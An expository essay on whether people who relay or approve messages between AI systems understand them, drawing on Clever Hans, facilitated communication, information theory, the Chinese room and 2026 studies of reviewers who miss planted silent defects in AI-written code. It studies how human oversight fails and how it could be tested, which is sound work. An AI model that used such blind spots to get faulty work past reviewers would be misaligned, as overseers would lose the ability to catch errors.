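A relay who summarises can make the same kind of mistake with words. The waterworks operator may have put "today" in her summary because she knows maintenance usually takes a day. If someone later asks where the word came from, she may sincerely answer that it was in the planning system's request.

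People lose track of who wrote what when they work with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), researchers had people come up with ideas and then elaborate on them, with or without AI at each step, and later asked them the source of each part. When people had used AI for the idea but written the elaboration themselves, their odds of correctly attributing the elaboration were 65% lower than those of people who had done both steps alone. For example, if someone working alone would be right 80% of the time, odds 65% lower would mean being right about 58% of the time. People who used AI for both steps did somewhat better than those who mixed the two, which suggests that mixed work is especially hard to untangle. Participants were less confident when AI had been involved, but overall they still overrated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for elaborations.

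### Feeling that one understands

A facilitator who denies any influence gives the other person too much credit, while a relay who has only copied a message may take too much. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this second error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people in their experiments felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail, and then their confidence fell sharply. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* reports that people overrate their explanations more than they overrate abilities such as remembering a film or making an international phone call. People who try to recall a film soon notice the gaps, but they can use a toilet all their lives without having to explain how it works.

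People can feel that they understand something better when they know that someone else understands it. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists did not. They also rated their ability to explain it higher in the first case. One explanation is that people treat experts' knowledge as partly their own. A simpler one is that people became suspicious when they read that scientists did not understand something, since they were also less sure that it existed. A relay is constantly in the position of someone told that the experts understand, because the sending system writes as if it knows exactly what it means.

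Explanations written by AI can strengthen the impression of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers showed people charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised the average rating of perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96, and also raised trust. We can't determine from those ratings alone whether people understood the decisions better or only felt that they did.

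In an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues, also described in *Irresponsible Counselors*, people who read explanations of an AI model's behaviour felt that they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. This test is close to the definition of comprehension for a relay, which depends on answering new questions.

Experiments on learning have found a similar gap. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants at European universities worked on an academic concept and a logic puzzle using one of four versions of an AI assistant. Those with an ordinary chatbot, which is what most relays would use, reported high understanding but learned the least. Those given guided hints learned the most. A version built around self-explanation took more effort, but the people who used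 it judged their own understanding most accurately.

Ease of use can be just as misleading. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), students found fully automated AI notes the easiest to use but had the poorest comprehension after using them. They still did worse after being allowed to consult the notes and correct their answers. Students did better with a version that gave them intermediate material to work with, and they said the effort it took helped them understand.

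People can overrate themselves even when AI help improves their performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their results by about 4. Such people might do well on a test taken with the AI and still judge poorly whether they could manage without it.

People may also misjudge how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code with or without an AI assistant. The assistant did not improve their scores on a four-question quiz, and with it their reaction times on a side task were 11.2% slower, a sign of a heavier mental load. Yet their ratings of the workload did not differ significantly. A relay who feels no strain may therefore still be too busy to notice an error.

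A philosophy student interviewed for *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning* described reading an AI-written paragraph so fluent that the student felt sure of having understood the concept, but later "could only repeat the AI's wording". The student discovered this alone, and only on trying to rebuild the argument in other words, which someone who only copies messages never has to do.

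### Asking a relay, and training one to be neutral

Self-reports can be partly accurate. In the first *Clever Hands* experiment, students who had given more correct answers also tended to estimate that they had, with a correlation of .76. But those students worked alone and had nobody else to credit. When people had a partner, the credit they gave depended on their belief in the method, not on how much of their own knowledge they had used. A relay who says, "I just pass on what the system writes," may reveal more about their view of the system than about what happened to the message. "I understood it" is no more reliable, at least until the relay has tried to explain the message or predict what will happen next.

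Self-reports can still help testers decide what to check. A relay who says they were confused probably was, and one who names a phrase they added gives the tester something to look up. But confidence alone doesn't show that a relay understands, because a relay who doesn't understand may also be confident.

Training relays to be neutral may not solve the problem. Facilitators were already instructed to be neutral, and they still wrote other people's messages. The former facilitator who wrote *Can facilitators NOT cue their clients, even if they wanted to?* doubts that they could stop even if they tried. The *Clever Hands* results give this doubt some support. Instructions and a prize failed to keep people's knowledge out of their answers, and a film debunking the method changed only how much credit they gave. Wegner and colleagues caution that their inducements may have been too weak, so better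 training might work. The fuller explanation of randomness seemed to help somewhat, since students who had it scored 64% on easy questions instead of 82%, although the two groups took the test under different conditions.

The prize left people more confident that they had been neutral. Such training could backfire in the same way, so asking the trainees would be a poor way to check whether it worked.

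Neutrality is also the wrong goal for some relays. A copier can be neutral by pasting text without reading or understanding it. An approver is there to exercise judgement, and one who contributes none could be replaced by automatic approval. It would be more useful to ask a summariser to mark what they add. For example, the operator could write "tank minimum to 25% during maintenance" and put "I expect this to finish today" on a separate line under her own name.

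She would still need a way to notice the additions she doesn't know she is making. Faraday's sitters stopped pushing the table when they could see what their hands were doing, without being told to hold still. Software could help a summariser in a similar way by showing the original request beside her version and highlighting every word she had added. It would highlight "today" before she sent the message. It would have to show her changes, because showing only the finished message would be like the facilitator's screen, where fluent words strengthened the belief that somebody else had written them.

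## What changes when the person stands between two AI systems?

Facilitators wrongly believed that the words came from someone else. When a relay copies a message, the words do come from elsewhere, but the relay may not understand them. The table compares the roles in the two older cases with those in a channel between AI systems.

| | Clever Hans | Facilitated communication | Relay between AI systems |
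|---|---|---|---|
| Who is supposed to understand | The horse | The non-speaking person | The relay |
| Who supplies the content | The questioner | The facilitator | The sending system |
| What failure looks like | The horse fails when he can't see anyone who knows the answer | The message contains what the facilitator knows | The message arrives intact, but the relay can't answer new questions about it |

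In facilitated communication, the helper adds everything and believes they add nothing. A relay who copies adds nothing and may believe they add judgement.

This difference reverses the result of the message-passing test. When the researchers at the O.D. Heck centre hid the picture from the facilitator, the right word stopped appearing. If someone hid the planning system's request from the waterworks operator, say in a sealed file that she forwards with one click, the control system would still receive every word. Checking whether the information got through exposes a facilitator who writes the messages, but a person who only copies them passes even without having seen them.

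### Why copying gets a perfect score

Information theory gives "getting through" an exact definition that leaves out what messages mean. In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon and Weaver (1949) measure information by how many messages the sender could have chosen. If the only two options are the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", and both are equally likely, choosing either one conveys one bit. Weaver compares a communication system to a discreet clerk who accepts telegrams without paying attention to whether they are sad, joyous or embarrassing. A person who copies messages between two AI systems can work in the same way.

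Weaver also separates three problems: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether they lead to the desired conduct. A copied request can arrive accurately and lead to the desired conduct even if the person who passed it on understood none of it. The control system still receives the right characters and lowers the tank's minimum.

The standard measure of what gets through is mutual information. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, builds it from entropy, the average uncertainty about which message the sender will choose. For equally likely messages, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so eight possible messages give 3 bits. If M is the message and X is the text the relay forwards, their mutual information is

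I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X).

H(M) is the uncertainty about the message M before someone sees the forwarded text X, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference can't exceed H(M), and it equals H(M) when X is an exact copy of M.

The following hypothetical calculation applies these definitions to the waterworks. Suppose a tester prepares eight versions of the request. Each lowers the tank's minimum to 20%, 25%, 30% or 35%, either "during maintenance" or "until midnight". The tester picks one at random, so H(M) is 3 bits.

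| What the operator does | Information that gets through |
|---|---|
| Copies the request without reading it | 3 bits |
| Approves every request without reading it | 3 bits |
| Reads the requests and blocks both versions that go down to 20% | 2.75 bits |
| Reads the requests and always writes "tank minimum to …% today" | 2 bits |

The summariser loses one bit of information because she passes on the figure but not the duration. The careful approver loses less. When she blocks a request, someone who knows her rule can tell that the figure was 20%, but not the duration. If 20% would run the pumps dry, she did her job by blocking the request, but she scores lower than an operator who approved everything.

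So mutual information between the message and the forwarded text is a good measure of how well a cable transmits a message, but a poor measure of whether a person understands it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes the meaning a sender wants to convey, the signal the sender emits, the signal that arrives and the meaning the receiver reconstructs. Comprehension depends on that reconstruction, but a person can copy the signal exactly without trying to work out what it means.

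### Testing the answers

Asking the operator whether she understood is no substitute for testing her, because she may not have understood that question. Shannon and Weaver illustrate the difficulty with a story about Karl Krall, who owned some supposedly clever horses at Elberfeld. When critics suggested that the horses were reacting to small head movements, Krall asked the horses whether they could see such movements, and they spelled out an emphatic "No".

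A tester needs to ask something whose answer would be different if the message were different. Call the question Q, the operator's answer Y, and the cues available to her C. The condition to test is

I(Y; M | C, Q) > 0.

This means her answers must still depend on the message when the question and the cues are held fixed. The quantity on the left equals H(Y | C, Q) − H(Y | M, C, Q), which measures how much the message improves predictions of her answer by an observer who already knows the question and the cues. Scarlett gives the general formula, but its use as a condition on relays is an inference from it, not a published finding.

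Suppose every request arrives with the label "routine", and the tester asks what the control system will do during the work if the tank is at 28%. The system will leave the tank alone if the new minimum is 20% or 25%, and refill it if the new minimum is 30% or 35%. An operator who works this out scores 1 bit, because her answers change with the message. An operator who sees "routine" and always answers "leave it alone" scores zero, although she is right half the time.

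A person who understands the requests will meet this condition if the right answers differ between messages and the messages vary while the cues stay the same. If the screen shows an accurate summary of each request, holding the summary constant also holds the message constant, so even a person who studied every word would score zero. The tester would have to remove the summary or make it vague enough to fit several different requests.

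Meeting the condition doesn't show that the operator understands the message. If the tester asks what figure the request gave, she can recite "25%" from memory without knowing what it refers to. Her answers would then carry 2 bits about the message, twice as much as correct answers to the question about a tank at 28%. The choice of question therefore matters more than the size of the score, since a higher score doesn't mean more understanding.

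The questions must therefore require inference. For example, the tester could ask what will happen at half past midnight if the engineers are still working and the tank is at 38%. If the lowered minimum applies "during maintenance", it is still in force and the pumps stay off. If it applies "until midnight", the old 40% minimum has returned and the pumps start. The tester must also keep changing the questions, because an operator who hears the same one often enough can memorize that "until midnight" goes with "pumps start".

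A consistent mistake also satisfies the condition. Someone who mistook a minimum for a maximum might get every answer backwards, and her answers would depend on the message as strongly as correct ones. By Scarlett's formula for a two-way choice, an operator who is right nine times out of ten and one who is wrong nine times out of ten both score about 0.53 bits, so the tester has to report accuracy as well.

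Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, ran into the same problems when they tested whether one language model could convey a concept to another. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and wrote an instruction to reproduce the labels. The first model then applied both the original instruction and the second model's instruction to new texts, and the researchers measured the mutual information between the two sets of labels.

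The study did not rely on asking the second model to name the concept, because the model could pick up traces of the original wording and produce something that sounded like the rule without being able to apply it. The study also reported accuracy alongside mutual information, since a model that reversed every label would get the maximum mutual information score. Reversed rules accounted for only 1.3% of the information in the study's data, but the problem might be larger for people who confuse two technical terms.

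Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that testing on new items did not remove every shortcut, because a simple rule such as "longer than the median" also works on new texts. Success therefore shows that the labels followed some rule that a model could state, though perhaps not the intended one. An operator could similarly pass a whole series of questions by treating every figure below 28% as harmless, unless one of them asked about a different tank level.

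### Cues in an AI channel

Pfungst had to discover that Hans was watching the questioner's head, but a tester working with software can list many of the cues beforehand because someone put them on the screen.

A summary is the most obvious one. If a box above the request shows "Lowers tank minimum to 25% during maintenance", the operator can answer questions without reading the request. She may understand the summary, which has some value, but she would miss any instruction it left out. The condition includes C because otherwise an operator who read only accurate summaries could get full marks for understanding requests she had never opened.

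A recommended reply reveals even more to the approver. If the software has already highlighted the "approve" button, an approver who follows the recommendation will be right whenever the software is right. The tester learns something about her only from requests where the recommendation is wrong or missing.

Formatting can also point to an answer. The operator can see where to object from a red border around an unusual figure, and what to forward from a grey box with a "copy" button. She may also take good prose as a sign of quality. Marwala, in an article for United Nations University, warns that people often mistake fluency for correctness, and an experiment on chains of AI rewriting gives his warning some support. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model pass on a 195-word news story 100 times, with no person in between. On average, about 9 of the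 story's 26 facts survived, and most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps.

Across the five studies in that paper, people rated the texts from such chains as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them. Some loss was to be expected, because each step's instruction was to share "the important parts". The chains also used only one model. Still, the result shows that a text can look better while containing less, so good writing is a poor reason for an operator to approve a request.

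The receiving system's reaction is the cue most like the one Hans used. Suppose the operator sends a summary and the control system replies that it can't identify the tank. She changes one word at a time and resends the summary until the reply is "Done". She has produced a working message much as Hans produced a correct number, by continuing until she got a cue to stop. A tester who wants to know what she understood should question her before the system reacts.

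The test can add cues. If the tester asks "Do you see a problem?" only when there is one, the operator can answer correctly from the question alone. She might also paste the question into a chatbot on her phone. If the tester knows about the chatbot's reply, they can count it among the cues, and an operator who only repeats it will score zero. Otherwise she will seem to understand, because no formula can hold fixed a cue that the tester hasn't noticed. Pfungst had the same difficulty with the keeper who happened to know some of the dates.

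### Gaps that the receiving system fills

Suppose the operator's summary is only "lower the tank minimum for maintenance", and the control system sets it to 25%, matching the planning system's figure. The control system may have supplied the number itself, since 25% may be what either system would choose for routine maintenance. In that case, her omission did no visible harm, and the match doesn't show that she conveyed the figure.

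Language models share enough background to make this a realistic worry. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. In one version of the task, participants exchanged no messages and had no reason to match each other's answers. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 37% for two different models and 14% for two people.

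Instructions to differ reduced matching but did not eliminate it. When offered a reward for giving different answers, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for people. Different models matched 9% of the time, so a channel between two companies' models should have less of this problem than one between two copies of the same model. These rates come from naming cities and flowers, so they can't be applied directly to tank levels.

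Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim et al. (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong together. Even so, if the planning system has chosen an unsafe figure, the control system's acceptance of it is only weak evidence that the figure is safe or that the operator relaying it checked it.

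Engineers sometimes build systems that rely on this kind of gap-filling. In *Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery* (2025), the sender leaves out some characters to save capacity, and a language model at the other end restores them. In *KGRAG-SC* (2025), the sender and receiver hold the same network of facts, so the receiver can infer links that were lost in transmission. In a test of a relay, the receiver's ability to recover missing information hides what the relay left out.

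The data processing inequality, a theorem in Scarlett's notes, implies that if the control system could learn about the request only from the operator's text, its behaviour could contain no more information about the request than her text did. A correct setting would then show that her text had conveyed the figure. But when the two systems share background, the control system can also guess what a similar system would have asked for, so a correct setting does not prove that her text conveyed the figure.

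A tester can rule out this explanation by choosing the figure at random, since shared training doesn't help a model predict a random draw. If the figure in the request is 33%, the summary omits it and the control system still chooses 25%, then the 25% did not come from the request. The mismatched trials of facilitated communication relied on the same reasoning. But even if the control system chooses 33%, the tester has learned only that the operator's text contained the figure, which she could have copied without understanding it.

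### Taking the person out of the room

The philosopher John Searle described the extreme case of a person who produces perfect output without understanding it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good.

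Inference questions would not reveal Searle's lack of understanding. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. If the rules are good enough, Searle can produce the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story is about a restaurant. His answers would satisfy the condition above if the tester left the rulebook out of C. A relay today could use a chatbot as the rulebook.

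One forerunner of Searle's room looks even more like a chain of relays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each takes binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day, they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Each student changed the numbers rather than copying them, so a person who transforms a message before passing it on may understand it no better than one who pastes it.

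Searle argued that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese, because he could run the program himself and still not understand the language. The most common reply, which the encyclopedia calls the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works.

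Testing a human relay doesn't require settling that dispute, because defenders of the systems reply accept that the man himself doesn't understand. Even if the operator, the two AI systems and their software together understand the request, the waterworks still needs to know whether the operator can notice a mistake, because that is why it put her there. Some critics think the man in the room might understand Chinese after all. The test doesn't depend on that either, because comprehension for a relay means what she can answer and notice without help.

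People outside Searle's room can see only what comes out, but a tester at the waterworks can ask the operator to step away from the screen, leave her phone behind and talk about the request. If someone questioned Searle in English about the Chinese story, he would have to admit that he didn't know what it was about.

Searle's reply about memorising the rules suggests another precaution. Once he had memorised them, he could leave the room and still write correct Chinese answers to Chinese questions, so removing the rulebook would not be enough to test his understanding if the questions stayed in the same form. The operator may likewise have learned which typed answers go with which typed requests. The tester could instead give her a drawing of the tank and ask her to mark the level at which the pumps will start.

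## How well do people understand the AI work they approve?

A person's approval alone reveals little about how well they understand the work. Researchers can learn more by planting an error, which means deliberately putting a known fault into the material to see whether the person checking it notices. In 2026, several teams tried this on people who check AI-written code. These people were not fully relays, because the code did not go on to a second AI system, but they did an approver's job. Code suits this research because researchers can establish whether it is correct.

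### Six tasks with a coding agent

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said it "snapped me out of it" when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Another pointed out that even a long exchange with an AI can be mindless if the person only types replies such as "yes" and "no".

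The researchers then ran a laboratory experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a single function that a gym might use to manage its classes and bills. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before handing the code in, they had to get it past hidden automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

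In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not catch.

One participant did nothing on their final silent-defect task, which left 71 results. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| What the function did | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
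|---|---|---|---|
| Merged overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Listed who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Reported each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Built a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
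| Merged duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Added up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The success rate varied ninefold between tasks, while average confidence stayed close to 4. Any overall success rate, including the 39%, therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they resolved the defect. A person can do well on the first two and still fail on the third.

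### Where the checking broke down

The researchers used participants' messages, test code and activity logs to follow each attempt step by step. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. They went on to fix it in 26 tasks, and resolved it in two more by other means, such as reading and editing the code.

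These counts also show how the 43 unsuccessful attempts ended.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant | 5 |
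| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks. In the billing task, asking the agent to "check" its code or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed that the code ignored refunds, although cancellations were part of the task. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the problem at once, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, participants had to ask themselves what could go wrong with a refund.

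Some participants left this thinking to the agent. One copied the instructions to it and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. This could work if the person knows what the tests cover and leave out. A participant in the tags task noticed that the supplied example left out mixed capital and lowercase letters, tried a mix themselves and saw the code fail.

The five people who ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result are especially relevant to testing comprehension, because their activity logs would look like those of careful checkers.

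The counts for the intermediate steps are less certain than the total of 28, because a researcher had to judge what each message or test was for. When a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material, the two agreed 75% of the time.

Participants improved in the second half of the session. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds (92% of the time in the first and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of the second-round tasks, up from 31%. Practice may have helped them choose better tests. They had also seen their first-round results before starting the second round, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap". Someone at work who has never been told about a missed error wouldn't have that reason to be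 suspicious.

### Confidence, time and body signals

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they failed to resolve a silent defect. Their average rating was only slightly higher when they succeeded. The average also barely changed in the second round, although they had just seen how their first three solutions turned out.

A possible reason is that people's confidence depends on the flaws they notice. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect. When a student thought an output had minor flaws, their confidence in that judgement was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale. The students may have been right about most of the outputs. But if people become less confident only when they see a flaw, their confidence can't help them tell whether they have missed one.

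Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' silent-defect tasks, participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were informative mainly for comparing the same person across tasks, since people may use the scale differently. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may also have made them feel more thorough.

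Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference in time spent looking for it was smaller.

Participants also paused more in the successful tasks, going without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% in the unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, although some may have been waiting while the agent made a correction. How fast they typed, how much they deleted and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. This makes sense, because a person can be busy rerunning an uninformative example, or may be working out how the code handles a refund while sitting still.

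Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, their eyes settled on a new point about 147 times a minute when they succeeded and 167 times when they failed. But among the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once, the pattern was reversed, with about seven more of these fixations a minute in the successful task. The overall difference therefore probably reflected how different people move their eyes rather than how carefully they checked.

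A watch recorded participants' heart activity and breathing, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure. The readings mostly showed people calming down as the session went on. Averaging over a whole task could hide a brief reaction when someone spotted a fault, so better measurements might still work. For now, an employer could not use a smartwatch to tell whether an approver understood the work.

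### After a visible failure

Overall, Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that an obvious failure made participants more careful and so better at finding the next silent defect. Participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the same round.

Timing may have mattered, though. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that a single success restored their trust.

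This result is suggestive, but it comes from very few people. The 24 tasks came from 12 participants and the 11 tasks from six. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The rate of 1 in 11 is also well below the usual success rate of about 40%. If the effect of the warning had simply worn off, participants should have resolved four or five of the 11. Either the correct task made them less careful than they had been before any warning, or chance accounts for part of the gap.

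The operator at the waterworks may check the next request closely after the planning system makes an obvious mistake, then relax after one that looks fine. A larger experiment could test this by varying the number of correct requests between the obvious mistake and the next hidden fault.

### Missing a defect and understanding nothing

Someone who misses a defect may still understand most of what they approved. In the class-times task, 11 of the 12 participants failed to resolve a defect that merged a class ending at ten with one beginning at ten. A participant could overlook this case and still explain correctly how the code handled overlapping classes.

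The experiment tested only whether people noticed one fault at a time. If the researchers had also asked new questions, such as what the code would do with three overlapping classes, they could have distinguished people who had missed a detail from people who had no idea how the code worked.

Some participants approved work they knew they had not fully understood. One, who had accepted the code and relied on tests, said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." Programming skill apparently helped more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no measurable difference.

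### Judging a rule written by AI

Shorter material might be easier to check. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of reading all the code an AI writes. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition, such as "the total equals the charges minus the refunds", and stops the program with an error if the condition is false.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to decide whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what short functions did. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

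The programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, even though the second figure looks like guessing. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They were also inclined to say yes, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The gap was largest for a function that lists the items two lists share, without repeats. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it would reject a right answer if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. As with the back-to-back classes, programmers had to think of a particular case to see the fault.

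Programmers who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one. Nobody had to fix anything, so the extra time could not have gone into repairs. This result therefore supports the link Dissanayake and colleagues found between time and careful checking, although the difference is smaller here.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. Accuracy was 54% when a comment left out part of what the assertion required and 63% when there was no comment, though that difference could be chance. But the incomplete comments did raise confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, which fits the illusion of explanatory depth. A one-line summary above a request could also make the waterworks operator more confident without improving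 their understanding, especially if it leaves out how long the change should last.

Kaufman and colleagues also listened to ten other programmers think aloud. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that would break it. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, seven were wrong.

The assertions came from older OpenAI models, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. People should therefore have fewer errors to catch, but they may also have more reason to expect the work to be correct.

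### Accepting code suggestions

A planted error can be as small as one wrong line. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 first-year programming students who used a tool that suggests the next line of code as they type. Students could press the tab key to accept a suggestion. The researchers had the tool occasionally suggest a line that did not fit, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. They called these suggestions attention checks and did not tell the students about them in advance. A student failed a check by accepting the line unchanged.

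Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key failed more checks, with a strong correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built in, because accepting a bad suggestion fails a check and also raises the student's acceptance rate. Students who spent longer on suggestions before acting tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.26.

Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with how well a student's finished program worked (−0.17). One reason may be that students could accept a bad line and correct it later. The scores also bunched at the extremes, as 22 of the 55 students passed all the program's tests and others handed in code that would not run.

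Passing a check doesn't show much understanding either. A student could pass by ignoring the suggestion and typing something else, and students ignored about 36 suggestions on average. Some presumably saw that the bad line was wrong, but others may never have read it. The same doubt would apply to an approver who rejects a faulty request, unless they also said what was wrong with it.

### How developers check AI agents at work

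Participants in an experiment have little to lose if they approve bad code. One person in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. To learn what happens in real jobs, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

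These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They set limits on what it could do, such as a list of things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large jobs into pieces that were easier to check. They seldom watched the agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards.

That final review was hard because they had not written the code. One developer described their understanding of such code as "very surface level" and had struggled to change something as small as a font size. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, they also had to consider whether it had changed anything else.

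To cope, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything that looked odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", the developer said. The feature worked, but the developer admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

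Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement protects somewhat against random slips, but not against mistakes that the two models share.

Some developers were much stricter. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer worked on part of a larger system. In meetings, the developer had to answer colleagues' questions about exactly how the code behaved. Those meetings informally tested the developer's comprehension, because colleagues could ask about things the AI agent that wrote the code had not explained.

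Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. Taking them is reasonable for a prototype, but tests that passed misled people about the silent defects. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews show what some experienced users did, but not how common each habit was or how many errors it let through.

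### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to monitor how it operates, and to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The article also covers interpreting the system's output correctly, staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding or stopping it.

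Understanding a system's limitations is different from understanding a particular message. The waterworks operator could know that the planning system sometimes gets tank levels wrong and still not notice that today's figure is wrong. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were in this position. The researchers had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet one later explained that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". The requirement to interpret output correctly is closer to the definition of comprehension for a relay.

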